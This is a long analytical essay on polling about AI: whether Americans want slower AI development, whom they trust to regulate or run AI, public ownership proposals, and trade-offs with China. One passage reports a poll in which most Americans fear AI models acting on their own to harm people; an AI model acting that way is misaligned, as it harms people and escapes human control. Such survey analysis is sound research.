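Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. His main worry is losing his job. Slowing research at frontier laboratories might do little for him if today's technology can already drive his truck. He might gain more from limits on how quickly haulage firms adopt it, or from help finding other work. But someone who fears losing control of AI has a direct reason to want slower research.

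Many Americans share Theusch's worry. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. But only 30% of employed adults in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

YouGov's May poll is evidence against fear for jobs being the main reason people say AI is moving too fast. Adults under 30 were the most likely to fear that AI would replace jobs they or their families rely on, with 60% at least somewhat worried, but they were less likely than older people to say AI was moving too fast. People over 65, many of them retired, were the most likely to say so. This comparison of age groups does not rule out that, among people of the same age, those who fear for their jobs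 are keener on a slowdown.

Many people are also unhappy about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed having one built in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February 2026, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 24% named blackouts, ahead of job losses at 21%. Cheaper power or stricter planning rules might satisfy these people without slowing AI. But if enough towns refuse data centres, companies will have less computing power and research will slow down, whether or not the residents wanted that.

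Many people also worry about losing control of AI. CBS found in September that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. About 8 in 10 of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Many people evidently have both concerns, so asking them only for their biggest one will miss part of what they think.

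Some people worry about AI but don't mind how fast it is developing. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI could make people lazy and weaken their connections with each other, but "the speed doesn't really bother me". There must be many like her. YouGov found in spring 2026 that 75% of Americans want more regulation, and Pew found in February that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly. If both figures are right, at least 12% want more regulation without thinking that AI is moving too fast.

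The share who say "too fast" is therefore an upper limit on the share who want slower frontier research for that reason, and is probably well above the actual figure. To find that figure, a pollster would have to offer those respondents several remedies, including retraining, cheaper electricity, limits on adoption and slower research, and ask which they preferred.

### Other countries, and AI experts

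British opinion on the most advanced AI systems looks similar to American opinion. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. This is weaker evidence than the American figures because ControlAI wants such a ban and the poll is almost two years old.

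The comparable data from a wider range of countries measure how people feel about AI rather than whether they want it to slow down. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across all the countries. Americans were among the most worried, so South Koreans may not share the American majority's preference for slower AI. People who are worried also may not want a slowdown, since they might expect more from regulation.

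AI experts have been more optimistic than the public, but they disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. None of the American public polls described above found close to 38% support for faster development, though none asked the same question.

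When Pew compared the views of American adults and experts in 2024, about half of the adults were more concerned than excited about AI, as were 15% of the experts. But similar shares of the two groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating it.

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50% of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited about AI, by 44% to 12%. People may overrate their own knowledge, but these results suggest that ignorance does not easily explain the public's worry.

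Both expert surveys predate the events of 2026, and some experts may have changed their minds since. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* cannot show whether the share of experts who want faster progress has fallen from 38%, because only people who agree with a petition sign it.

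## Whom people want to control AI

American polls seem to contradict each other on who should control AI. In 2026, two-thirds of adults doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, yet more than 60% of likely voters wanted the government rather than the companies to lead on safety standards. Much of the contradiction disappears if one separates four questions: whom people fear, whom they trust, who they think should write the rules, and who they think should own the companies. For example, a person can fear Google more than the government, trust neither, want the government to write the rules because someone must, and like the idea of a share in Google's profits.

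### Fear of companies and of government

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of 1,002 registered voters named big tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% named big government. In 2019, 35% had named big tech and 58% big government. Big tech's 5-point lead in 2026 could be chance, but the gap has shifted by 28 points since 2019, and chance would rarely shift it by more than 9 points between two polls of about 1,000 people. Trump was president in both years, so a change of president cannot explain the shift.

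The question did not mention AI, however, and "big tech" also covers social networks, phones and online shops. Chris Anderson, one of the two pollsters, thinks voters are questioning whether rapid growth has put "too much power in institutions largely outside of public accountability". He may be right, but Fox News doesn't report asking voters for their reasons. Voters' feelings about AI itself had softened a little. The share who called it innovative or helpful rose from 7% in 2023 to 14%, and the share who called it dangerous or said they were afraid of it fell from 16% to 10%.

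CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities of 2,064 adults polled in May 2026 thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to increase the companies' own power.

Many people also consider concentrated power a reason not to build advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults from September and October 2025, the same one that found nearly two-thirds support for an immediate pause. In the survey, 63% called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to develop "expert-level" AI, described as matching skilled professionals. For "superhuman" AI, described as far exceeding them, 65% said the concentration of power in whoever creates it was a good reason not to develop it.

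People gave nearly the same answer about every other risk on the list. Between 59% and 64% considered each of six risks a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. For superhuman AI, the range was 61% to 66%, with human extinction at 66%. Because a powerful company and human extinction got such similar answers, many people were probably just agreeing that each outcome would be bad, not judging how strong a reason it was to stop. People also saw reasons to go ahead, with 83% calling cures for diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

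People who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to worry about concentrated power, so ignorance does not explain the worry. Bryson Gillette tested people on which of 16 things AI could already do. Among the highest scorers, 75% considered concentrated power a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers.

### Low confidence in both

People who fear one institution may not trust another. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares how many American adults had "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The 2026 figures come from Pew's February survey, and each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

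| Little or no confidence in... | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubt about the government rose by only 5 points nationally, but it fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. The obvious explanation is Trump's return to office in January 2025, between the two surveys. When pollsters ask about "the U.S. government", many people evidently think of the people now running it. If so, Democrats and Republicans may swap places again after the next change of president, even if the regulator's staff and legal powers stay the same.

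Doubt about companies did not change overall, but it too fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. Perhaps Democrats now associate AI companies with the administration, or Republicans have come to share some of Trump's enthusiasm for the industry. At least 26% of adults lacked confidence in both government and companies in 2026 (67 + 59 − 100). If a survey question requires these people to choose between the two, their answers will show which they consider less bad.

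Another survey, from Anthropic (2026), found even less trust. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Of these, 43% trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so the low figure for AI companies was not skewed to flatter the sponsor.

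Of the same people, 71% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. So at least 51% wanted government involvement without saying they trusted the federal government to make decisions. Some of them may have had state governments in mind, but at least 32% wanted government involvement without saying they trusted either level. Many people who distrust the police would still call them after a burglary, and people may likewise want the government involved in AI without trusting it.

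Independent experts are popular partly because the words "independent" and "expert" are both compliments, while "federal government" calls to mind real politicians. Someone would also have to appoint and pay the members of an expert panel with power over AI, and respondents might trust the panel less once they knew who that was.

### Who should run the most capable systems

The most detailed study of which institutions Americans would trust is *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It surveyed 2,000 adults from RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the adult population. RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts, according to a companion report, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

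The researchers first asked how important it was that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 48% of people answered 10, and 78% answered 6 or more. Then came the main question: whom would they trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems? People chose one answer from seven, which appeared in random order:

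- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

More people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues found this striking because the same people cared a great deal about national competition: 72% had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% had rated their concern about Chinese leadership as high.

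To find out who preferred what, the researchers estimated a multinomial logit, a statistical model for choices among several options. It compares each option $j$ with "none of the above":

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{chooses } j)}{P(\text{chooses none of the above})} = a_j + b_{j1}x_1 + b_{j2}x_2 + \dots$$

Each $x$ is something known about the person, such as sex, income or a rating on one of the earlier questions. One more point on a rating multiplies the odds of choosing $j$ over "none of the above" by $e^{b}$. For the rating of monitoring and the choice of a multinational partnership, $b$ is 0.208, so each point multiplies the odds by 1.23. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5 ($e^{5 \times 0.208}$). The table converts the study's coefficients for all three ratings in the same way. An asterisk marks figures that chance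 could explain.

| Choice, compared with "none of the above" | One more point on importance of monitoring | One more point on importance of US leadership | One more point on concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.96* |
| Public-private partnership | 1.02* | 1.28 | 1.04* |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
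| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.12* |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.00* |

People who valued monitoring more were more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government, and less likely to choose private firms. Those more worried about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Sargent and colleagues infer that Americans may not accept foreign or international control until competition with China eases. They also write that the link between monitoring and multinational control holds even among people who see AI as a national contest. Their model does not test this, because it estimates one average effect of valuing monitoring for everyone, whatever they think of China.

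Every number in the middle column is above 1, so people who cared more about American leadership were likelier to choose any of the listed options, even a foreign government, over "none of the above". This supports the researchers' view that "none of the above" mostly attracted people without an opinion. But it would also have suited anyone who distrusted the whole list, or who wanted independent experts or a non-profit organisation in charge, neither of which was listed. The question about monitoring had mentioned a non-profit as an example of a responsible overseer.

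The words "manage and operate" also affect what the answers mean. The researchers chose them because they thought the public would find them easier to understand than abstract questions about governance. But a person who wants OpenAI to run its own models under strict federal rules could truthfully answer "private firms", and a reader would then count her as a supporter of industry control. The study is good evidence that Americans have no favourite institution for running advanced AI, but weaker evidence about who they think should regulate it.

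Answers also varied with income, sex and age. People from households earning $100,000 or more had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" as people from households earning under $25,000. Men had about 2.6 times women's odds of choosing private firms, and Millennials had nearly eight times the odds of Generation Z, although a ratio that large may mean only that very few of the youngest adults chose private firms. But in a Fox News poll in December 2025, it was women and younger voters who preferred to let the tech industry monitor itself. Even the direction of these differences depends on the question, so neither poll reliably shows which groups favour industry control.

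### Who should write the rules

In that Fox News poll, most voters wanted some part of government to oversee AI, but the list of options split them into three groups. Balara reported that 28% of the 1,001 registered voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 10% wanted no regulation. The industry was the most popular single option, although the three government options totaled 61%.

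But three of the options are parts of government, and together they received 61%. The industry came first only because support for government oversight was split among those three. State governments also narrowly beat Congress, but Congress and the president together received 35%, compared with 26% for the states. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure.

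Adding the three shares together assumes that people who chose one part of government would accept another before they accepted the industry, but some would not. For example, a Democrat who chose Congress might prefer Google to Trump. In a vote between government and industry, the industry would need more than 16.5 of the 61 points to win, or about 27% of the people who had chosen some part of government. If everyone who wanted no regulation also sided with the industry, about 19% would be enough. Fox did not ask for second choices, so the 61% is a plausible estimate of support for government oversight rather than a measurement.

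A poll that offered only two options produced a similar result. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 62% of 1,007 likely voters preferred government-led safety standards, 24% preferred company-led ones, and 14% were not sure. The questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows that people first read an argument for each side: that companies understand the technology best, and that the risks could affect the public and national security. Companies would write their own standards and judge whether they were meeting them under the company-led option, while the federal government would do both under the government-led one.

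This poll has weaknesses that Fox's lacks. Its respondents came from opt-in panels and had just answered five questions about safety reviews, several of which mentioned cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its industry option, letting companies review their own work, is also the least attractive form of industry leadership. Still, the two polls are more persuasive together than either is alone, because they had different samples, wording and sponsors, and both put government ahead of industry by more than two to one when Fox's options are added up.

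Democrats favoured government-led standards by 67% to 23% and Republicans by 61% to 25%. Yet only four months earlier, Pew Research Center had found Democrats more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. People apparently do not need much confidence in the government to prefer its standards to self-regulation by companies. They may also expect a future government to be better.

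When people can choose more than one answer, government rules and shared industry rules for AI each get majority support. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 54% of American adults thought the government should create rules for AI companies, and 53% thought companies should create a shared set of rules. Only 16% would let each company write its own. The figures add up to 123%, so many people chose more than one answer. They presumably see government rules and industry standards as complements, as in aviation or medicine, where companies help write technical standards that regulators enforce.

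*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll that also let people assign responsibility to more than one group. In that poll, 54% of registered voters gave the tech industry "a great deal of responsibility" for regulating AI, 51% gave it to the federal government, and 39% to state governments. This does not contradict the 62% to 24% result, because a voter can hold tech companies responsible for making AI safe without letting them decide what counts as safe.

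Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say when AI companies and the government disagree over AI safety. The government was again the most common choice, at 49%, compared with 15% for the companies. It fell short of a majority because respondents could say they were not sure, and 35% did. When the survey asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation.

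Verasight also asked about the suspicion that companies propose regulation to shut out their competitors. 43% thought such proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% thought both motives mattered equally. Many people therefore share Sacks's complaint about Amodei. But many of them do not conclude, as he does, that the government should regulate less, since 81% in the same survey would let the federal government block the release of a system it found to pose a risk.

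More people support outside testing than support any particular rule-maker. In the Gallup survey where 80% put safety rules ahead of speed, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. These polls are all American, though researchers have also compared government and company rule-making in seven countries.

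### Who should own the companies

Changing who owns AI companies is a more radical way to change who controls AI than imposing rules on them, and in June 2026 a large majority of Americans seemed to favour it. Verasight told people that a senator had recently proposed a law to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". In response, 21% strongly supported the proposal and 48% somewhat supported it, for the total of 69% that news reports quoted.

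The 69% figure comes from half of the sample, the 849 respondents whom Verasight randomly assigned to read about "a Senator". The other 841 read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% of them supported the proposal. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) attributes the 69% to all 1,690 people, for whom the combined figure would be about 66%. Sanders's name may have reduced support, but the 5-point gap could be chance because its margin of error is also about 5 points.

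Neither half of the sample could answer "not sure". In the same survey, about a third of people chose that option when asked who should have the final say on safety, which is arguably an easier question than one about corporate ownership. If a third had also answered "not sure" here, and they had come equally from both sides, support would have been about 46% and opposition about 21%, so more people would still have supported the idea than opposed it, but not a majority. The question also left out what the proposal would cost and who would vote with the public's shares.

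Sanders introduced the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, the day Verasight's interviews began. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to a public fund, so an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

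Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provided, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Half of a company's votes can block a decision that needs a majority but cannot pass one. In his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders connected this power with the speed of AI: "The American people must have the ability to slow it down".

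Critics object both to taking the stock and to what officials might do with it. The Next Web reports the argument that seizing half of a company would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that companies would compete for the government's favour instead of for customers. The fund would also appoint directors to the boards of rival companies, all with the same instructions. American law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating them, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this.

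The bill has little chance while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), but the general idea has supporters in both parties and in the industry. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. American Action Forum notes that the Trump administration has taken shares in more than a dozen companies. People can want the public to share in AI's profits without wanting officials to run the companies. A fund could hold nonvoting shares, but the Verasight poll cannot show how many of the 69% would have preferred that.

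### Dispersing control or moving it

The Sanders bill would spread AI companies' income across the whole population but give seven people half of the votes in every large AI company. Whether it counts as dispersing control depends on whether one looks at the income or the votes. Much of the polling is ambiguous in the same way.

In principle, most people oppose concentrated control. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% preferred a statement that AI must not create monopolies or "concentrate control in a few hands". Another 16% preferred a statement that accepted concentration because advanced AI takes huge resources to build, and 15% were not sure. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the first statement also promised that everyone would share the benefits and that the public would guide big decisions,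 so someone could choose it for those promises alone. Still, it led by 53 points and would probably remain ahead with fairer wording.

When asked concrete questions, though, most people accept a powerful central authority. The 81% who would let the federal government block a dangerous system support a power about as strong as any in the bills before Congress. Not many people want to divide that authority permanently between Washington and the states. In an AI Policy Institute poll of likely voters, 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress passed a federal law, 20% would let states set their own rules with no such limit, and 16% would not let states regulate AI at all.

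Most people want someone besides the government to check AI companies. In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported a review by independent evaluators before a powerful system is deployed. Since 81% of the same people supported a federal power to block releases, at least 70% supported both. (Neither question offered a "not sure" option, which probably raised both figures.) The evidence suggests that most Americans want the government, rather than companies, to make the final decision, and independent experts to examine the systems. That would divide control more than leaving it with about five companies, but much less than spreading it among many developers or the public. Support for spreading control that widely is largely untested, because these pollsters did not ask whether people would accept openly published models, or several regulators who could overrule each other, if this made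 AI somewhat less safe.

Americans are least certain about sharing control with other countries. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of its closest allies and 14% alone. But when Fox News asked in May 2026 about coordinating regulation with "other countries", which could include China, voters split 51% to 49%. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, while about 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a similarly even split over international coordination to slow the most advanced AI, and support fell when the wording included the United States giving up some control over its own decisions.

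## Whether people would accept slower AI if a rival country gained

Most Americans want their country to lead the world in AI, and most also want safety rules that might slow AI development. In RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). In the 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% of the same sample wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

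At least 59% of Gallup's respondents must have given both answers (79 + 80 − 100), and the two are consistent. People can call a goal very important without putting it above every other goal. A trade-off question shows which goal people would give up under the conditions the pollster describes. Gallup asked about accepting slower development but did not tell respondents that another country would overtake the United States as a result, so someone who thought the country was far enough ahead to slow down could expect to keep both the rules and the lead.

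### How much people care about leading

RAND's ratings don't establish its conclusion that Americans want winning the AI race to be a top national priority, because people rated AI leadership without comparing it with other national goals. Many people did care intensely, with 37% answering 10, but 13% chose the midpoint of the scale and 15% went below it.

Later polling suggests that much of the support is mild. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 22% of American adults called it extremely important for the country to be the world's leader in developing AI, 21% very important and 34% somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to Gallup's figure, but over two-fifths of that group chose only "somewhat". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 56% of those aged 65 and over called leadership extremely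 or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. So did 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party.

People also have different reasons for wanting their country to lead in AI. RAND found that those who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership higher, but were no more worried about China leading. It inferred that many people want the opportunities AI offers, while worry about China comes from their general view of that country. Familiarity with AI is weak evidence of motives, but the distinction matters because a person who fears China might be content if both countries slowed down, while a person who wants new medicines soon would still lose something.

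Unlike RAND's poll, AP-NORC's September 2026 poll asked the same people to rate several goals for the government's approach to AI, so the goals can be compared. Fortune reports that about 8 in 10 gave high importance to human control and to protecting workers, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Here too, respondents could rate a goal highly without giving anything up, but competing with China still came more than 30 points behind human control and protecting workers. Labow adds that the parties differed more over competition than over human control. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports the same order from a March poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include actors and musicians with their own reasons to want AI restricted.

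A person can rank human control above competition and still reject a slowdown if they expect it to make AI only slightly safer and the country to lose its whole lead. A pollster has to mention the rival country in the question to find out whether they would.

### When the price is China taking the lead

Change Research, an American polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead over China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were less supportive than Democrats and independents.

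In March 2025 the firm had asked voters about stricter rules with a milder downside, that American companies would become less competitive globally. Swartz reports that a majority in each party chose the rules. Most of the voters surveyed also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

Caution was also the most common choice, though not a majority, in a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Asked which was the bigger risk, 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development", and 23% were not sure. The 10-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of that size. But this is indirect evidence about pace, because a voter can consider weak regulation the bigger risk without wanting AI slowed.

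The clearest contrary result comes from a May 2024 poll of over 2,000 American adults by Public First, a British research consultancy. Respondents could choose for the United States to develop AI rapidly "to ensure it has the world's most powerful systems" or to develop it responsibly, even if this meant "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead". *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (Castro, 2024) reports that 43% chose rapid development and 35% chose responsible development. Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, which commissioned the poll and argues that the United States must stay at the frontier.

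In Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2024), support for caution was about the same whether or not the question mentioned China, which suggests that the prospect of a Chinese lead was not the main reason caution lost. When asked only about the benefits and risks of advanced AI, about a third of people wanted to slow its development, about another third wanted to keep the existing pace, and few wanted to accelerate. Many of those who liked the existing pace probably chose the frontier when they had to choose between that and caution. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways, but it suggests that Public First's respondents were less inclined to slow AI down in the first place than those in the 2026 polls.

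A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, is more direct evidence that concern about China changes answers, because the same people answered twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still preferred limits and 33% wanted the fastest possible development. The poll is undated and some years old. Its prompt covered only the danger from China, so it may have changed more minds than a debate with both sides would.

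| Poll of Americans | Price of caution in the question | For caution | For speed or the lead | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| America's New Majority Project, undated, second answer | China as world leader in AI | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become world leader | 43% | 33% | 23% |
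| Castro, May 2024 | Countries like China take the lead | 35% | 43% | 22% |

Support for caution is much lower in polls where choosing it meant China would lead in AI. However, the polls also differed in how they described the alternative to caution. Faster development meant fewer safety rules in Gallup's poll and more mistakes in Axios's, while Public First's frontier option had no drawback. Fox News also found 8 in 10 voters in favor of careful development in December 2025, with a question that mentioned China. The 16-point fall in America's New Majority Project's poll is therefore better evidence than the 45-point difference between Gallup and Public First of how much the prospect of a Chinese lead reduces support for caution.

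*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes the most recent result, a Politico poll published on September 16, four days after Amodei's essay. 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

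### Who Americans think is ahead

Asking people whether they would give up America's lead in AI presupposes that it has one, and few Americans are sure it does. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said they were about equal and 33% were not sure. American companies had the best models at the time, but they led by only a few percentage points on hard tests, according to Stanford University's AI Index as cited in The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Some of the people who chose China may have been thinking of other things, such as robots, factories or the low price of Chinese models.

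Another poll from about the same time found nearly the opposite. Public First surveyed over 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Futurism reports that 51% of the Americans put their own country ahead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that 24% said China was ahead. Pew's "equal" and "not sure" options don't explain the whole difference. If everyone who chose them had picked a country instead, China would still have had at least 36%. Either the two firms reached different kinds of people or asked about different things, or many Americans have no firm belief about who is ahead and their answers depend on how the question is worded.

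Opinion may not have changed between the two polls. In Public First's own 2025 polling, just over a quarter of Americans thought China had taken the lead, about the same share as in 2026. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the United States was gaining or losing ground on other countries, and 22% said it was falling behind, 34% said it was keeping pace, 12% said it was moving ahead, and 32% were unsure. About a third of Pew's respondents were also unsure, so a substantial part of the public answers questions about the AI race without a view of who is winning.

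What a person believes about the AI race should affect how risky a slowdown seems to her. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that President Trump said in June 2026, "We are leading China by a lot". A voter who believed him would have less reason to fear a short delay. The risk looks greatest to a person who thinks the countries are level, because any delay could then decide who leads.

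People who think China is already ahead may feel there is no lead left to protect, or they may want the United States to hurry and catch up. Pew's figures cannot show which reaction is more common. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% and 30%), and in Change Research's poll they were also more willing to accept stricter rules. That fits the idea that people give up a lead more easily if they think it is already lost, but Democrats differ from Republicans in many other ways, including their opinion of a president who wants to go faster.

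Pollsters could test whether being told that the United States leads in AI changes people's answers. They could tell a random half of their respondents that experts put American companies several months ahead, tell the rest nothing, and then ask everyone whether they would accept slower AI development if a rival country gained. Any difference between the two groups larger than chance would come from the information.

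People in most other countries face a different choice because their country has no lead in AI to lose. In 11 of Public First's 15 countries, including Britain, France and Canada, more people think China is ahead than think the United States is. Bhatti's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* describes a 2024 Public First poll of over 2,000 British adults, in which 43% preferred responsible development at the expense of speed and 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. Americans leaned toward speed by 8 points that month. The British may have been more willing to accept a slowdown because they had less to lose, though a 4-point gap is also about as large as chance could produce.

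### Whether slowing would achieve anything

Public First's 2025 survey found Americans of both parties torn over whether AI development could be slowed, and over whether slowing it would be worthwhile if China then took the lead. Some people may oppose a slowdown because they think it cannot work, even if they would like AI to develop more slowly.

A simple model shows how beliefs affect the answer. Suppose someone values the extra safety from slower development at $s$ and considers the loss of the American lead a harm of size $c$. She thinks that slowing would cause this loss with probability $p$. She should then favour slowing if

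$$s > p\,c.$$

If she thinks losing the lead is twice as bad as the extra safety is good, she favours slowing as long as she puts $p$ below 50%. When a pollster asks about rules that might let China lead, she may put the chance at 30% and choose caution. If the pollster instead tells her to assume that China takes the lead, $p$ is 100% and she chooses speed, even though her values are the same. This is one reason why Change Research could find a majority for strict rules that might mean losing the lead, while Public First, which made the loss part of the option, did not.

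The value of $s$ also depends on what other countries do. An American slowdown makes people safer from a dangerous system only if nobody else builds it on schedule. A respondent in Politico's poll could think that AI might destroy humanity and still see little point in slowing down alone, because Chinese companies might build the same system. Others would still see a benefit, for example if they thought American companies were more likely than Chinese ones to lose control of their systems.

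An agreement with China would address this problem, but most Americans don't trust China to keep one. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. People who distrust the party may still want an agreement with inspections.

### What "falling behind" leaves out

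"Falling behind" could mean that Chinese companies release a similar model three months before American ones, or that the United States never catches up. Most of these questions leave people to imagine how far behind the country would be and for how long, and don't mention the consequences. American companies might lose some customers if the country were second for a year, while being second for decades might weaken its armed forces. Whether a slowdown would shift control of AI to China depends on which of these happens.

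In 2024, Public First asked people to explain their choices. They had all read the same question, but their answers show that they had different ideas of what falling behind would mean. One Republican man was weighing AI safety against an attack on his country, because he feared that China could use better AI to "cripple our systems". Another simply didn't want China "ahead in anything". A Republican woman hardly minded losing the lead and thought another country could take it while the United States fixed its own problems. An older Republican man thought Americans could "deal with China better than the threat of AI amok".

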